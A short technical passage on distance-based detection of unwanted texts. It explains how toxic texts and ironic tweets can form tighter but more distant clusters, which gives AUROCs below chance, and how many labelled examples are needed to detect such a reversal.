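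Suppose the ordinary texts are centred on the reference point with a total variance of 9, while the toxic texts are centred 2 units away with a total variance of 3. The average squared distance from the reference point is then 9 for the ordinary texts and 4 + 3 = 7 for the toxic ones, so the toxic texts usually look more ordinary even though their centre is further away. In these tests, the toxic texts did form a tighter group with a more distant centre. So did ironic tweets compared with other tweets, where the AUROC was 43.5%.

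Ten other evaluations with the same kind of features showed no clear reversal of this sort. Five results were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. But an operator who fits a distance to ordinary texts cannot tell from those texts alone whether the unwanted ones will be more scattered or more alike. Labelled examples of the unwanted texts can reveal a reversal, but an AUROC of 44% is hard to distinguish from chance with fewer than about 200 examples of each kind.
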